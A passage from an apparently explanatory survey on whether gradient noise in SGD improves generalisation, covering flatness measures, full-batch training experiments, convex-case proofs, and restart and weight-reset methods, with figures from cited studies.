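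SGD cannot leave two arrangements once it enters them. One is a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, in a network whose activation function outputs zero at zero. The other is the pair of identical hidden units described earlier. Near either one, both the gradient and the noise are roughly proportional to the distance θ from it. Suppose the gradient multiplies θ by 1.02 per step on average, as it might near a saddle, and sampling randomly adds 0.25 to that factor or subtracts 0.25 from it. The factor is then 1.27 or 0.77, and its typical value, the square root of 1.27 × 0.77, is 0.989. After 1,000 steps, a typical θ has shrunk by a factor of about 70,000, although its average has grown enormously.

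In continuous time, with growth rate μ and noise of size ζθ, the arrangement attracts SGD if μ < ζ²/2. Mini-batch noise can therefore hold training at a saddle, or even at a local maximum of the loss, whereas under the escape theorems, noise that does not fade drives training away from such points. Holding training there takes a lot of noise, however. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, an unlearned mode grows at a rate of 2 per unit of time and its noise is about 20% of its size, so ζ²/2 is only 0.02 and the mode escapes.

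Losing units can improve performance on new data. Chen and colleagues find that, in a simplified two-layer linear network with noisy training targets, SGD does not learn modes whose strength is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate. Weak modes are the most likely to be errors in the data. Lowering the learning rate later also lowers the threshold, but the weak modes start so close to zero that they take a long time to appear.

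In experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 image classifiers, large clusters of hidden units had nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights after 100,000 to a million steps. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, as did keeping the high rate for longer before dropping it. The longer high-rate phase also gave higher final test accuracy, even though the training loss had stopped improving long before. Changing the batch size had no consistent effect on the number of distinct units. If sampling noise were the main cause, smaller batches should also have left fewer distinct units, so these experiments support a benefit from large steps more clearly than one from sampling.

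### Is a flatter solution a better one?

The points (2.06, 0.49) and (1, 1) both give uv = 1, so the drift more than halved the trace without changing the model's predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that this is a general problem. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by c > 0 and dividing the next layer's by c leaves every output unchanged, but can make the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. In the uv example, the point (10, 0.1) has a trace of about 100. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum also fails, because the same rescaling makes that volume infinite for every minimum of a simple ReLU network.

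The objection rules out comparing two networks by the sharpness at their particular weights. It is weaker against the drift, because the drift also determines the scaling. In a diagonal linear network whose features all have mean square 1, the trace is the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over the features. For a fixed coefficient βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, this sum is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, where it is 2|βⱼ|. Minimising the trace over the whole valley therefore first balances each pair of weights, which changes no prediction, and then minimises the sum of |βⱼ|, which does change predictions and favours sparse solutions. Blanc and colleagues found a similar benefit when recovering a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Runs with and without label noise both soon fitted the measurements, but only the run with noise went on to recover the matrix. In both problems the true answer had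 the kind of simplicity that the trace penalty favours, which is not guaranteed for real data.

Evidence from trained networks on whether flatter minima generalise better is mixed. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large 2020 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which sharpness measures correlated with performance on new data better than any other kind of measure. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested the link with two sharpness measures that do not change when layers are rescaled. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer models on small-image datasets, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat minima. Among models trained without any of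 these, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test performance. But the regularised models, including those trained with SAM, were often sharper than the plain ones and did better on new data. Flatness may therefore help to rank networks trained the same way, but it is a poor guide for comparing networks trained in different ways.

Theoretical work also shows that flat solutions can perform poorly on new data. For the logistic loss, used in classification, *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that a network can fit every training point and still be arbitrarily flat. This loss curves less as predictions become more confident, so an overfitted network can look flat just because its predictions are very confident. For this loss, flatness does guarantee good performance in regions where the predictions are not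 too confident. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima and the solutions found by SAM can both perform poorly on new data, even when the loss is convex.

Others blame the choice of flatness measure. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) replace the trace of the Hessian with its "soft rank", roughly a count of its significant curvatures. They prove that the soft rank captures the expected gap between training and test loss for well-calibrated networks, under conditions on how prediction errors relate to the network's derivatives. But their result does not show that the drift of noisy-label SGD improves predictions, because that drift lowers the trace.

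### Sensitivity to the sample

Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) argue in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD avoids solutions that depend on the quirks of one dataset. Their explanation does not assume that flat minima are better. A good solution should change little if we collect the training data again. Statisticians estimate this sensitivity with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data and measures how much the answer varies. Mini-batches are also samples from the training set, and the variance penalty from the previous section steers SGD away from weights where their gradients differ widely.

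One test of the idea used two-weight losses, each the average of 30 functions drawn with replacement from a pool of 30. Every function in the pool had a minimum at (7, 7) and a peak or pit at one of eight other places. An unlucky draw could stack several pits in one spot, creating a minimum that the full pool does not have. In the plotted case, this spurious minimum was both deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7), yet SGD went to (7, 7). Over all runs, the average test loss was 14.0 for GD, 5.3 for SGD, and about 11 for GD with added noise that did not depend on the data. A preference for wide or deep minima would have favoured the spurious minimum, so the way the noise varies from place to place must account for much of SGD's advantage. SGD still did badly from some starting points.

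Their theory approximates the expected gap between test and training loss by

½ tr(HV),

where V is the average squared change in the final weights when one training example is replaced by a new one. The formula answers Dinh's objection in part. If we multiply a weight by c, its curvature falls by a factor of c² and its squared change rises by c², so the product stays the same. Lan and colleagues bound this quantity by two terms, and the variance penalty controls only the first. The derivation assumes small learning rates and a solution that moves little when one example changes.

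Adding both terms explicitly to the training of a diagonal linear network gave a best test loss 14% lower than adding the first term alone. Adding a simplified version of the second term to a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, also lowered the test loss on average, but training took about 2.2 times as long. The added term could do harm when both the penalty and the learning rate were large. These network experiments compare SGD with SGD plus a penalty and include no full-batch run. They suggest that penalising sensitivity to the sample can help, but they do not measure how much of that sensitivity ordinary mini-batch noise already removes.

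## The case that full-batch training can match mini-batch training

One argument that noise leads to better solutions is that networks trained with large batches tend to do worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) measured this in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, using six networks that classified images or speech sounds. They trained each network with Adam until the loss stopped improving, once with batches of 256 and once with batches holding 10% of the training set. Both runs fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch run was less accurate on test data for every network, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

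Keskar and colleagues also measured how much the training loss could rise within a tiny box around the final weights, and found that it could rise about 9 to 220 times more for the large-batch solutions. They concluded that noise pushes small-batch training out of sharp basins, while large-batch training stays in the basin where it starts. To test this, they began training with small batches and switched to large ones after different numbers of epochs. An early switch gave the usual poor accuracy, but a late one gave high accuracy and a flatter minimum.

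Another of their experiments casts doubt on sharpness as the cause. When they trained on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, the large-batch runs still reached sharp minima, but they came within about 1.5 points of the small-batch runs on two networks and beat them on two others.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, in *Train longer, generalize better*, blamed the number of updates. For the same number of passes through the data, a batch of 4,096 gives 32 times fewer updates than a batch of 128. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, so large-batch runs end closer to where they began. With a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, small batches reached 92.83% accuracy and large ones 86.10%. Three changes closed the gap:

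- Raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size gave 89.30%.
- Changing batch normalisation gave 90.50%. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using averages over the batch, and the "ghost" version takes those averages over small blocks.
- Training for 32 times as many epochs, so that the number of updates matched, gave 93.07%.

With all three changes, large batches beat small ones on five of the six small-image tasks and were 0.13 points behind on the sixth. For AlexNet on the much larger ImageNet dataset, accuracy was 57.1% with small batches, 41.2% with large batches, and 59.5% with large batches after the changes.

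These results show that a large batch does no harm in itself, but the training was still noisy. The noise in one update has covariance η²Σ/b, so raising the learning rate η with the square root of the batch size b keeps it constant. The adapted large-batch runs took as many updates as the small-batch runs, with about the same noise in each. Testing whether training needs noise at all required removing it.

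### From 75% to 95.7% without mini-batches

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match SGD with full batches, however much computation it took. They cite an earlier study in which You and colleagues (2020) could not tune full-batch descent to match SGD's performance, even in long runs.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random flips and crops. Their SGD baseline used batches of 128, momentum of 0.9, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) and a learning rate that rose to 0.1 and then fell to zero. After 300 passes, or 117,000 steps, it reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. Full-batch gradient descent with the same settings took 300 steps and reached 75.42%. They then improved the full-batch run in stages, keeping each change as they added the next.

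| Training run | Steps | Final training loss | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 0.52 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning rates | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty on blocks of 128, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
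| Gradient penalty on blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run had a training loss about 300 times SGD's because it had taken so few steps, not because it was stuck in a bad minimum. Training for ten times as many steps cut the loss by a factor of 15. In the longer run, the learning rate rose to 0.4 over the first 400 steps and fell to about 0.1 by the end. Scaling SGD's learning rate in proportion to the batch size would have given 39, and scaling it with the square root of the batch size would have given about 2.

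Even at a learning rate of 0.4, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly before recovering, because full-batch training becomes unstable at large steps. Much smaller learning rates removed the jumps but made training too slow. Geiping and colleagues instead clipped the gradient, shortening it to a length of 0.25 whenever it was longer. In mini-batch training, clipping mainly limits the effect of an unusual batch. In full-batch training, it limits how far the weights move in one step without changing the gradient's direction, much like lowering the learning rate wherever the slope is steep. With clipping, training loss matched SGD's, and the spread in accuracy between runs fell from 1.2 points to 0.1.

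These two changes closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Full-batch training now fitted the training data as well as mini-batch training did, but its error on held-out images was about 6%, compared with about 4% for mini-batch training.

For the last two points, Geiping and colleagues added shuffled SGD's implicit penalty, (η/4) · mean‖∇L_B‖², to the loss. For the batches B, they divided the training set into blocks of 128 images and never reshuffled them. The exact gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian, so they estimated it from the difference between each block's gradient at the current weights and its gradient at a point 0.01 further along that gradient. This roughly doubles the computation.

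At a peak learning rate of 0.4, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the learning rate to 0.8 raised it further, to 95.54%. Without the penalty, the same doubling had lowered accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75%. Doubling the learning rate also doubles the penalty's coefficient, so the gain may not come from longer steps alone.

Reducing the block size from 128 to 32 makes the variance part of the penalty about four times as strong. This raised accuracy to 95.68%, which matched SGD.

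None of the changes was enough alone. Training for only 300 steps with all of them gave 86.28% accuracy. Training for 3,000 steps with the penalty but without clipping gave 91.08% in a single run. Extending training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps brought no further improvement.

With the same settings, full-batch training beat the SGD baseline by 0.3 to 0.4 points on three other image classifiers, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16 it fell half a point short and required raising the clipping length to 1.0.

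### Ruling out other sources of randomness

Replacing mini-batches with the full training set does not remove all the randomness. Random flips and crops change the images at every step, so the full-batch gradient still varies. Batch normalisation can also add noise if the blocks of images it averages over keep changing. Geiping and colleagues avoided this by keeping the blocks fixed.

To remove the randomness in the images, they made ten randomly altered copies of every training image before training began and used only those. Full-batch descent on this fixed set of 500,000 images reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. From a given initialisation, the full-batch run is deterministic apart from tiny rounding differences in GPU arithmetic. They also repeated the main experiment in a slower mode that eliminates those differences, and accuracy was essentially unchanged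 at 95.66%.

They also trained without altered images. The modified full-batch method reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its original settings and 90.07% for SGD with double the learning rate. The comparison with the doubled learning rate is fairer, since the full-batch method's settings had also been adjusted, though for the earlier experiment.

Another test used the same mini-batches in the same order in every epoch. SGD's accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%, and this loss appears to come from batch normalisation. With group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch, accuracy was 94.55% with reshuffling and 94.44% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. SGD therefore does not need a fresh random draw at every epoch. Its batch gradients still differ from the full gradient, so this test does not remove gradient noise as defined here.

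Adding simple noise to the full gradient did not close the original gap. Noise of a fixed size lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and noise proportional to the gradient raised it to 79.25%. These runs used the baseline settings, which trained the network too briefly to fit the training set, so they are weak evidence of what noise could do for a well-trained network. Geiping and colleagues cite other studies in which noise with a more suitable structure improved large-batch training.

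The penalty barely changed SGD's accuracy, which went from 95.70% to 95.81%, within the variation between runs. This fits the view that SGD already gets most of the penalty's benefit from its mini-batches, since a good regulariser that the SGD baseline simply lacked should have helped SGD as well. Using both clipping and the penalty lowered SGD's accuracy to 93.23% in a single run.

### What the result does not settle

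Full-batch training took 1/39 as many steps as SGD but ten times as many passes through the data, 3,000 instead of 300. Because the penalty requires a second gradient, full-batch training needed about 20 times as much total computation as SGD, and about 200 times as much on the tenfold dataset. Geiping and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use.

The experiments refute the claim that good performance on new data requires gradient noise, but they don't show that full-batch training works as well on other tasks or that noise has no effect. When the team reshuffled the blocks in every epoch, which brings back some randomness, accuracy rose from 95.68% to 95.91%. The team also notes that full-batch descent with large steps may behave chaotically, so its path could look random and have some of the same effects as noise, even though each step is determined by the last.

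*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) suggests that the effect of sampling may depend on other training choices. It analyses a theoretical model in which each update uses a random fraction of the training data. Without explicit regularisation, sampling slows training but leaves the final error on new data unchanged. With regularisation, sampling changes the final error too.

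The penalty also makes it debatable whether the method counts as full-batch training, because calculating it requires the gradient of each block, which the full gradient alone does not provide. The experiment shows that training can work without noisy steps, but its last two points of accuracy came from information about how the examples differ.

### A proof that the full gradient is not enough

SGD can have an advantage over full-batch gradient descent (GD) even when the loss is convex and there are no bad local minima or saddle points to escape. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) studied this case in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, with the weights confined to a ball of radius one and a bounded slope for each example's loss. They proved that SGD can come within ε of the lowest possible average loss on new data in about 1/ε² steps, while GD can need about 1/ε⁴.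 If GD takes only as many steps as SGD, it may overfit.

*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, by Amir, Carmon and colleagues, extends the result to every method that uses only the full training loss and its gradient. Momentum, adaptive step sizes, and data-independent noise or regularisation do not help. With n training examples, SGD reaches an error of order 1/√n after about n steps, while a full-batch method needs about n² steps. Each full-batch step computes n gradients, so the full-batch method computes about n³ gradients in total, compared with about n for SGD.

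The proof constructs a problem in which the full gradient keeps pointing partly in a useless direction. Lowering one useful weight, u, reduces the loss on every example, with a slope of ε. The problem also has many useless weights. Each example penalises negative values of a random half of them, so the best solution leaves them alone. But with enough of them, some will by chance escape the penalty in every training example. Another term in the loss pushes these unpenalised weights down, one at a time.

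Each full gradient then has a component of size ε along u and a component of size 1 along some useless weight. Suppose the method has lowered T useless weights by c each. It has then lowered u by εTc, which reduces the loss on new data by ε²Tc. New examples, however, do penalise many of the useless weights, and this costs at least ½c√T on average. The gain exceeds the cost only if

ε²Tc > ½c√T, or T > 1/(4ε⁴).

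For ε = 0.1, that is 2,500 steps, while 1/ε² is 100. SGD avoids the problem on its first pass because each new example has not yet influenced the weights. That example's gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient on new data, including the penalties that earlier examples missed.

The theorem describes a worst case, and its construction needs an enormous number of weights. A useless weight escapes the penalty in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 30 training examples, only about one in a billion escapes, and the proof needs more than T that do. The theorem shows that no general guarantee for full-batch methods can match SGD's, but it does not predict a gap in any particular network. If its n² rate applied literally to CIFAR-10, full-batch training would need 2.5 billion steps, whereas Geiping and colleagues needed 3,000.

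The theorem does not contradict their experiment either. Amir, Carmon and colleagues point out that the gradient penalty and batch normalisation both use mini-batch statistics, so the method is not full-batch by their definition. In their setting, no regulariser that does not use the individual examples could have the same effect with a reasonable amount of computation.

Full-batch GD can outperform SGD under other assumptions. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) reports that full-batch GD needs fewer examples than one-pass SGD to learn a single-index model, in which the output depends on one direction in the input. Because full-batch GD can reuse examples and one-pass SGD cannot, the comparison measures more than the effect of noise.

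### A 53-point gap from 80 steps

In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) reports a much larger gap for a convolutional network with about 814,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay. SGD with batches of 32 reached 85.52% test accuracy, while full-batch GD reached 32.71%. Johannsen takes this as evidence that stochasticity plays a critical role in training.

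The two runs differed in much more than their noise:

| | SGD, batches of 32 | Full-batch GD |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Epochs | 80 | 80 |
| Updates, from these figures | about 125,000 | 80 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 36.7% |

Full-batch GD had a tenth of SGD's data and about 1,600 times fewer updates, each with a learning rate five times smaller. The learning rate times the number of updates, a rough measure of how much training each run received, was 625 for SGD and 0.08 for GD, a ratio of nearly 8,000. The experiment's own rule of scaling the learning rate with batch size would have given GD a rate of about 0.39.

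The run had barely begun to fit its data, since its training accuracy was only 36.7%. In this it resembles the untuned full-batch run of Geiping and colleagues, which reached 75.42% after 300 steps and improved greatly with more steps. The 53-point difference therefore shows that 80 small steps are too few, but not what full-batch descent would reach after proper training.

Johannsen's comparison between mini-batch sizes is more informative. All the SGD runs reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 85.52% with batches of 32 to 83.27% with batches of 2,048. The run with the larger batches took only about 2,000 updates, so the number of steps could again explain some of the difference. Even so, the 2.25-point gap is about as large as the one Geiping and colleagues still had to close after their full-batch run matched SGD's training loss.

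### Larger datasets and language models

Most of the evidence from larger tasks comes from comparing one mini-batch size with another. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) found that performance on new data varied with batch size when training a 61-million-weight Transformer. According to the paper, this is usual when the other settings are not extensively retuned, and the larger learning rates that help image models can make Transformers unstable.

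Batch size also affects which optimiser works best. Adam usually outperforms SGD by a wide margin on language models. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned both carefully and found that SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. Anyone comparing full-batch and mini-batch training on language models would therefore have to choose and tune the optimiser separately for each, or they might mistake a poor choice of optimiser for an effect of noise.

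*Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) does this kind of tuning on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. It trains a ResNet-18 with 13 batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, searching for the best learning rate and momentum at each size. Every run makes three passes over the data, so a batch size of 4,096 allows only 938 updates. Even the largest batch contains only 0.3% of the training set.

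The full-batch recipe requires so much computation that a direct test at this scale is difficult. If it again took 3,000 steps with two gradients per image, training on ImageNet would need about 7.7 billion image gradients, equivalent to 6,000 ordinary passes through the data. That is 2,000 times the budget of each run in the momentum study.

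## Restarting from fresh or partly reset weights

Full-batch gradient descent follows the same path every time it starts from the same weights, so reaching a different endpoint with the same update rule requires different starting weights. A stalled mini-batch run can also be restarted this way, which changes its weights without relying on gradient noise.

### How many starts it takes

Let p be the chance that a random initialisation lies in a good basin. If k starts are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

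1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent start has probability p = 0.3 of reaching a good minimum, the chance that at least one of five starts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The average number of starts needed is 1/p, about 3.3 here. The height of the barrier around a bad minimum does not affect these results, because no run has to climb it. Under Gaussian noise, doubling the barrier height squares the exponential factor in the waiting time to escape, but it leaves p unchanged as long as the basins keep their size.

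In the tilted valley described earlier, the saddle between the shallow minimum and the deep one lies at y ≈ 0.10. A start drawn from a standard normal distribution falls on the deep side 54% of the time, so finding the deep minimum takes fewer than two starts on average.

The method's weakness is that p can be tiny. Suppose the loss is a sum of 20 such valleys, each with its own weights. A random start is good in all 20 with probability 0.54²⁰, or about one in 220,000. Noise can correct the weights for one valley at a time, so it doesn't need a start that is good in all 20. The decaying learning rate that Ozgul and colleagues studied handles losses of this kind in a polynomial number of steps.

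In practice p is also unknown, and a run of failures is evidence that it is low. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a language model's repeated attempts at a problem and averages the result over problems of different difficulty. This average can differ greatly from the formula's value at the average p. If half of training problems have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0, the mean p is still 0.3, but five starts succeed only 49% of the time.

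### When to abandon a run

Bad runs are often slow runs, and then the question is how long to wait before starting again. Let Ψ(t) be the share of runs that have not reached the target after t epochs, and suppose we restart any unfinished run every P epochs. The first attempt reaches its epoch t + 1 only if it is unfinished after t, so it lasts Ψ(0) + Ψ(1) + … + Ψ(P − 1) epochs on average. With probability Ψ(P) it fails, and the expected time from there is the same as at the beginning. Writing E[T_P] for the mean time to the target,

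E[T_P] = ΣΨ(t) + Ψ(P) · E[T_P], and so E[T_P] = ΣΨ(t) / (1 − Ψ(P)),

where the sum runs from t = 0 to P − 1.

Suppose 30% of runs finish at epoch 10. With a restart at epoch 10, the sum is 10 and the denominator is 0.3, which gives a mean of 33 epochs. Whether that is good depends on the other 70%:

| Epochs the slow runs need | Mean without restarts | Mean with a restart at epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
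| 200 | 143 | 33 |
| 30 | 24 | 33 |

Restarting at epoch 10 and letting runs continue take the same time on average when the slow runs need about 43 epochs. At epoch 10, such a run has 33 epochs left, which equals the mean time to finish from a fresh start with restarts. Restarting is faster on average when a slow run has more than 33 epochs left. If runs were restarted at epoch 9 instead, no run would ever finish, because even the fast runs need longer than that.

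If a run has the same chance of finishing in every epoch, however long it has already trained, restarting does not change the expected time to finish. Once the weights have settled into a minimum, the chance that noise carries them over a barrier is also roughly the same in every epoch. A restart then helps only because the new run might avoid that minimum.

Choosing P requires knowing Ψ. For cases where Ψ is unknown, Michael Luby and colleagues proposed in 1993 a schedule of run lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, … Its expected total time exceeds that of the best fixed cut-off by at most a logarithmic factor. In the example with 200-epoch slow runs, the schedule takes about 41 epochs on average if one unit is 10 epochs, but about 220 if one unit is a single epoch, which is worse than never restarting.

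### A thousand runs of one classifier

In *First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2025) measured Ψ for a real network. They trained 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random starts, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.02 and no data augmentation. A run finished when its test accuracy first reached 72%.

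After about 28 epochs the unfinished runs settled into a near-steady state. Their number kept falling, but the spread of accuracies among them kept the same shape. A reset at epoch 50 therefore acts on much the same mix of networks as a reset at epoch 100, and the mean time from the reset to the target, τ, should be the same in both cases. If one reset is usually enough, the mean total time is

E[T_P] = ΣΨ(t) + Ψ(P) · τ.

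Measuring τ at a single late epoch then predicts the result for many reset intervals. Meir and colleagues tried two partial resets. Shrink-and-perturb multiplied the weights by 0.4 and added a fresh initialisation multiplied by 0.1. The other method re-initialised the 30% of weights with the smallest absolute values. They found that τ was about 3 epochs for shrink-and-perturb and about 5 for the reset of small weights, and that it barely changed between P = 10 and P = 100.

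| Procedure | Best interval predicted | Predicted speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | about 20 epochs | about 3 times |
| Re-initialise the smallest 30% of weights | 7 epochs | about 8 times |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 3 epochs | about 16 times |

Meir and colleagues then trained networks at every interval and found a best speed-up of about 21 times for shrink-and-perturb. The predicted speed-up of 16 was somewhat low, but the predictions ranked the procedures correctly. Hardly any run can finish in the first few epochs, so the predicted time for shrink-and-perturb is about 3 + 3 = 6 epochs. A speed-up of 16 therefore implies that training without resets took roughly 100 epochs on average.

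Another of their results counts against reading this as escape from bad minima. With the target raised to 75%, none of the 1,000 runs reached it within 100 epochs, so Ψ stays at 1, the denominator of the restart formula is zero, and a cold restart gains nothing. If unlucky basins had been the problem, at least a few runs should have succeeded. Instead, they all ended in the same narrow range, which suggests that the training recipe set the limit.

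Test accuracy is also a weak target. It doesn't show whether the training loss had stalled, since a network can fit its training set perfectly while its test accuracy does not improve. At 72%, accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a sampling error of about 0.45 points, and stopping at the first reading above 72% favours lucky readings. The target was also low. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, reached 83.8% with the same kind of network, without augmentation or resets, by using momentum and tuning the learning rate. The 21-fold speed-up was measured against a slow recipe and may be much smaller against a well-tuned one.

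### Staying close to the old solution

Repeated local search starts each attempt at a random point, while iterated local search starts near a good earlier solution but far enough away to avoid falling back into it. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) classifies shrink-and-perturb as a form of iterated local search.

With the settings that sped up the image classifier, shrink-and-perturb rarely gets a weight over a saddle like the one in the tilted valley. The valley's shallow minimum lies at y ≈ 0.95. Multiplying by 0.4 moves the weight to 0.38, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 if initial weights are standard normal. The weight has to end up below 0.10 to reach the deep basin, which happens about once in 360 tries. Raising the noise factor from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the probability to 29%, but more noise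 also preserves less of the old solution.

Chebykin and colleagues train several networks in parallel, replacing the weakest with copies of the strongest and adjusting settings such as the learning rate during training. When progress stalls, they restart by applying shrink-and-perturb to half of the networks and giving the other half completely new weights, in case the old ones are in a region that shrink-and-perturb cannot leave. They do not claim to have observed such a region.

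### The harm of continuing from old weights

Shrink-and-perturb came out of a different problem. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, asked what happens when new data arrive and training continues from the existing weights. They trained a model on a random half of a dataset until it converged, then on the whole dataset, and compared it with a model trained on the whole dataset from a fresh start. These are the accuracies on held-out CIFAR-10 images:

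| Model and optimiser | Fresh start | Continued from old weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The ResNets trained from old weights fitted the training data as well as those trained from fresh weights, so the harm did not come from being trapped at a high loss. A few epochs on half the data were enough to cause it. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, suffered no significant harm. The harm therefore seems to require a loss with many different solutions, where the first round of training affects which one the second round reaches.

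Ash and Adams also tested whether more noise or longer steps would help continued runs, using batch sizes from 16 to 128 and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. Some continued runs matched a fresh start but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so these runs had in effect discarded the first round of training. Weight penalties improved the continued runs, but fresh starts still did better because they benefited from the same penalties.

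Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before each new round closed the accuracy gap. In one experiment, a ResNet received CIFAR-10 in groups of 1,000 images and trained to convergence after each. Multiplying the old weights by 0.6 let it match the accuracy of restarting from fresh weights each round, and it trained much faster.

Ash and Adams attribute this to an imbalance in gradients. After the first round the network is confident about the old examples, so their gradients are tiny and the new examples dominate the updates. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λᴸ. With λ = 0.6 and five layers, the output shrinks to about 8%. All the class scores shrink by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same but the network is much less confident. The loss on the old examples rises, and their gradients grow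 to a size comparable with those of the new ones. Adding noise without shrinking the weights also raises this loss, but it damages what the network has learned, and it did not fully close the gap.

Ash and Adams suggest that the reset likely restores the ability to learn from all of the data, which fits the measurements of the gradients. They also suggest that the first round of training might rule out simpler solutions that the reset makes reachable again.

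### What remains after tuning

If resets rescue training from poor solutions, they should be worth adding to a good recipe too. Zaidi and colleagues trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to find out. They split each training run into stages, applied a partial reset between stages, and kept the total number of gradient steps the same as in ordinary training. For a ResNet-18, the test accuracies were:

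| Dataset and recipe | Ordinary training | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no other regularisation | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with data augmentation | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation, learning-rate decay and weight decay | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100, no other regularisation | 55.5% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100, with augmentation, learning-rate decay and weight decay | 77.9% | 77.5% |

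The gain from resetting weights disappears as the training recipe improves. This was also true of a layer-wise method that re-initialises the later parts of the network stage by stage. Each reset caused a sudden drop in accuracy and a quick recovery, and networks trained without other regularisation gained from as many as 25 resets.

Zaidi and colleagues conclude that resets act as a regulariser whose effect overlaps with that of the usual regularisers. Ash and Adams likewise note that applying shrink-and-perturb at every step would amount to strong, noisy weight decay. Good recipes may instead avoid bad minima by other means, such as a high initial learning rate, so that resets are not needed to escape them. This cannot be ruled out from the accuracies alone. The one advantage resets kept in the tuned recipe was that accuracy depended less on the exact learning rate and weight decay.

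There was an exception. When some of the training labels were wrong, resets improved accuracy substantially even alongside carefully tuned regularisation.

### Going back to a checkpoint when labels are wrong

A network trained on partly wrong labels first learns the general patterns in the data and only later memorises the errors. Bae, Song and Jeong (2024), in *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, exploit this order. They save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights with the lowest loss so far on a validation set. At each training step, they reset the network to the checkpoint with a small probability, such as 0.001, and then continue training.

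The idea comes from statistical physics, where stochastic resetting means sending a randomly moving searcher back to a fixed point now and then. Suppose the target is a distance L away, the searcher drifts towards it at speed v, and D measures the strength of its random motion. Resetting shortens the mean search if

Lv / 2D ≤ 1,

that is, if the randomness is strong compared with the drift. Resets then cut short the trips that wander off in the wrong direction. With a strong drift towards the target, resets mostly undo progress.

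Smaller batches strengthen the random motion, and more wrong labels weaken the drift towards good weights, so Bae and colleagues predicted that resets would help more in both cases. They confirmed this in a small convolutional network. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, resets raised test accuracy from 84.8% to 90.0% when 20% of the labels were wrong, from 80.8% to 86.3% at 40%, and from 72.9% to 79.5% at 60%. The runs without resets already used the weights with the lowest validation loss, so these gains exceed what early stopping alone provides. Two well-tuned methods designed for wrong labels gained nothing significant from resets.

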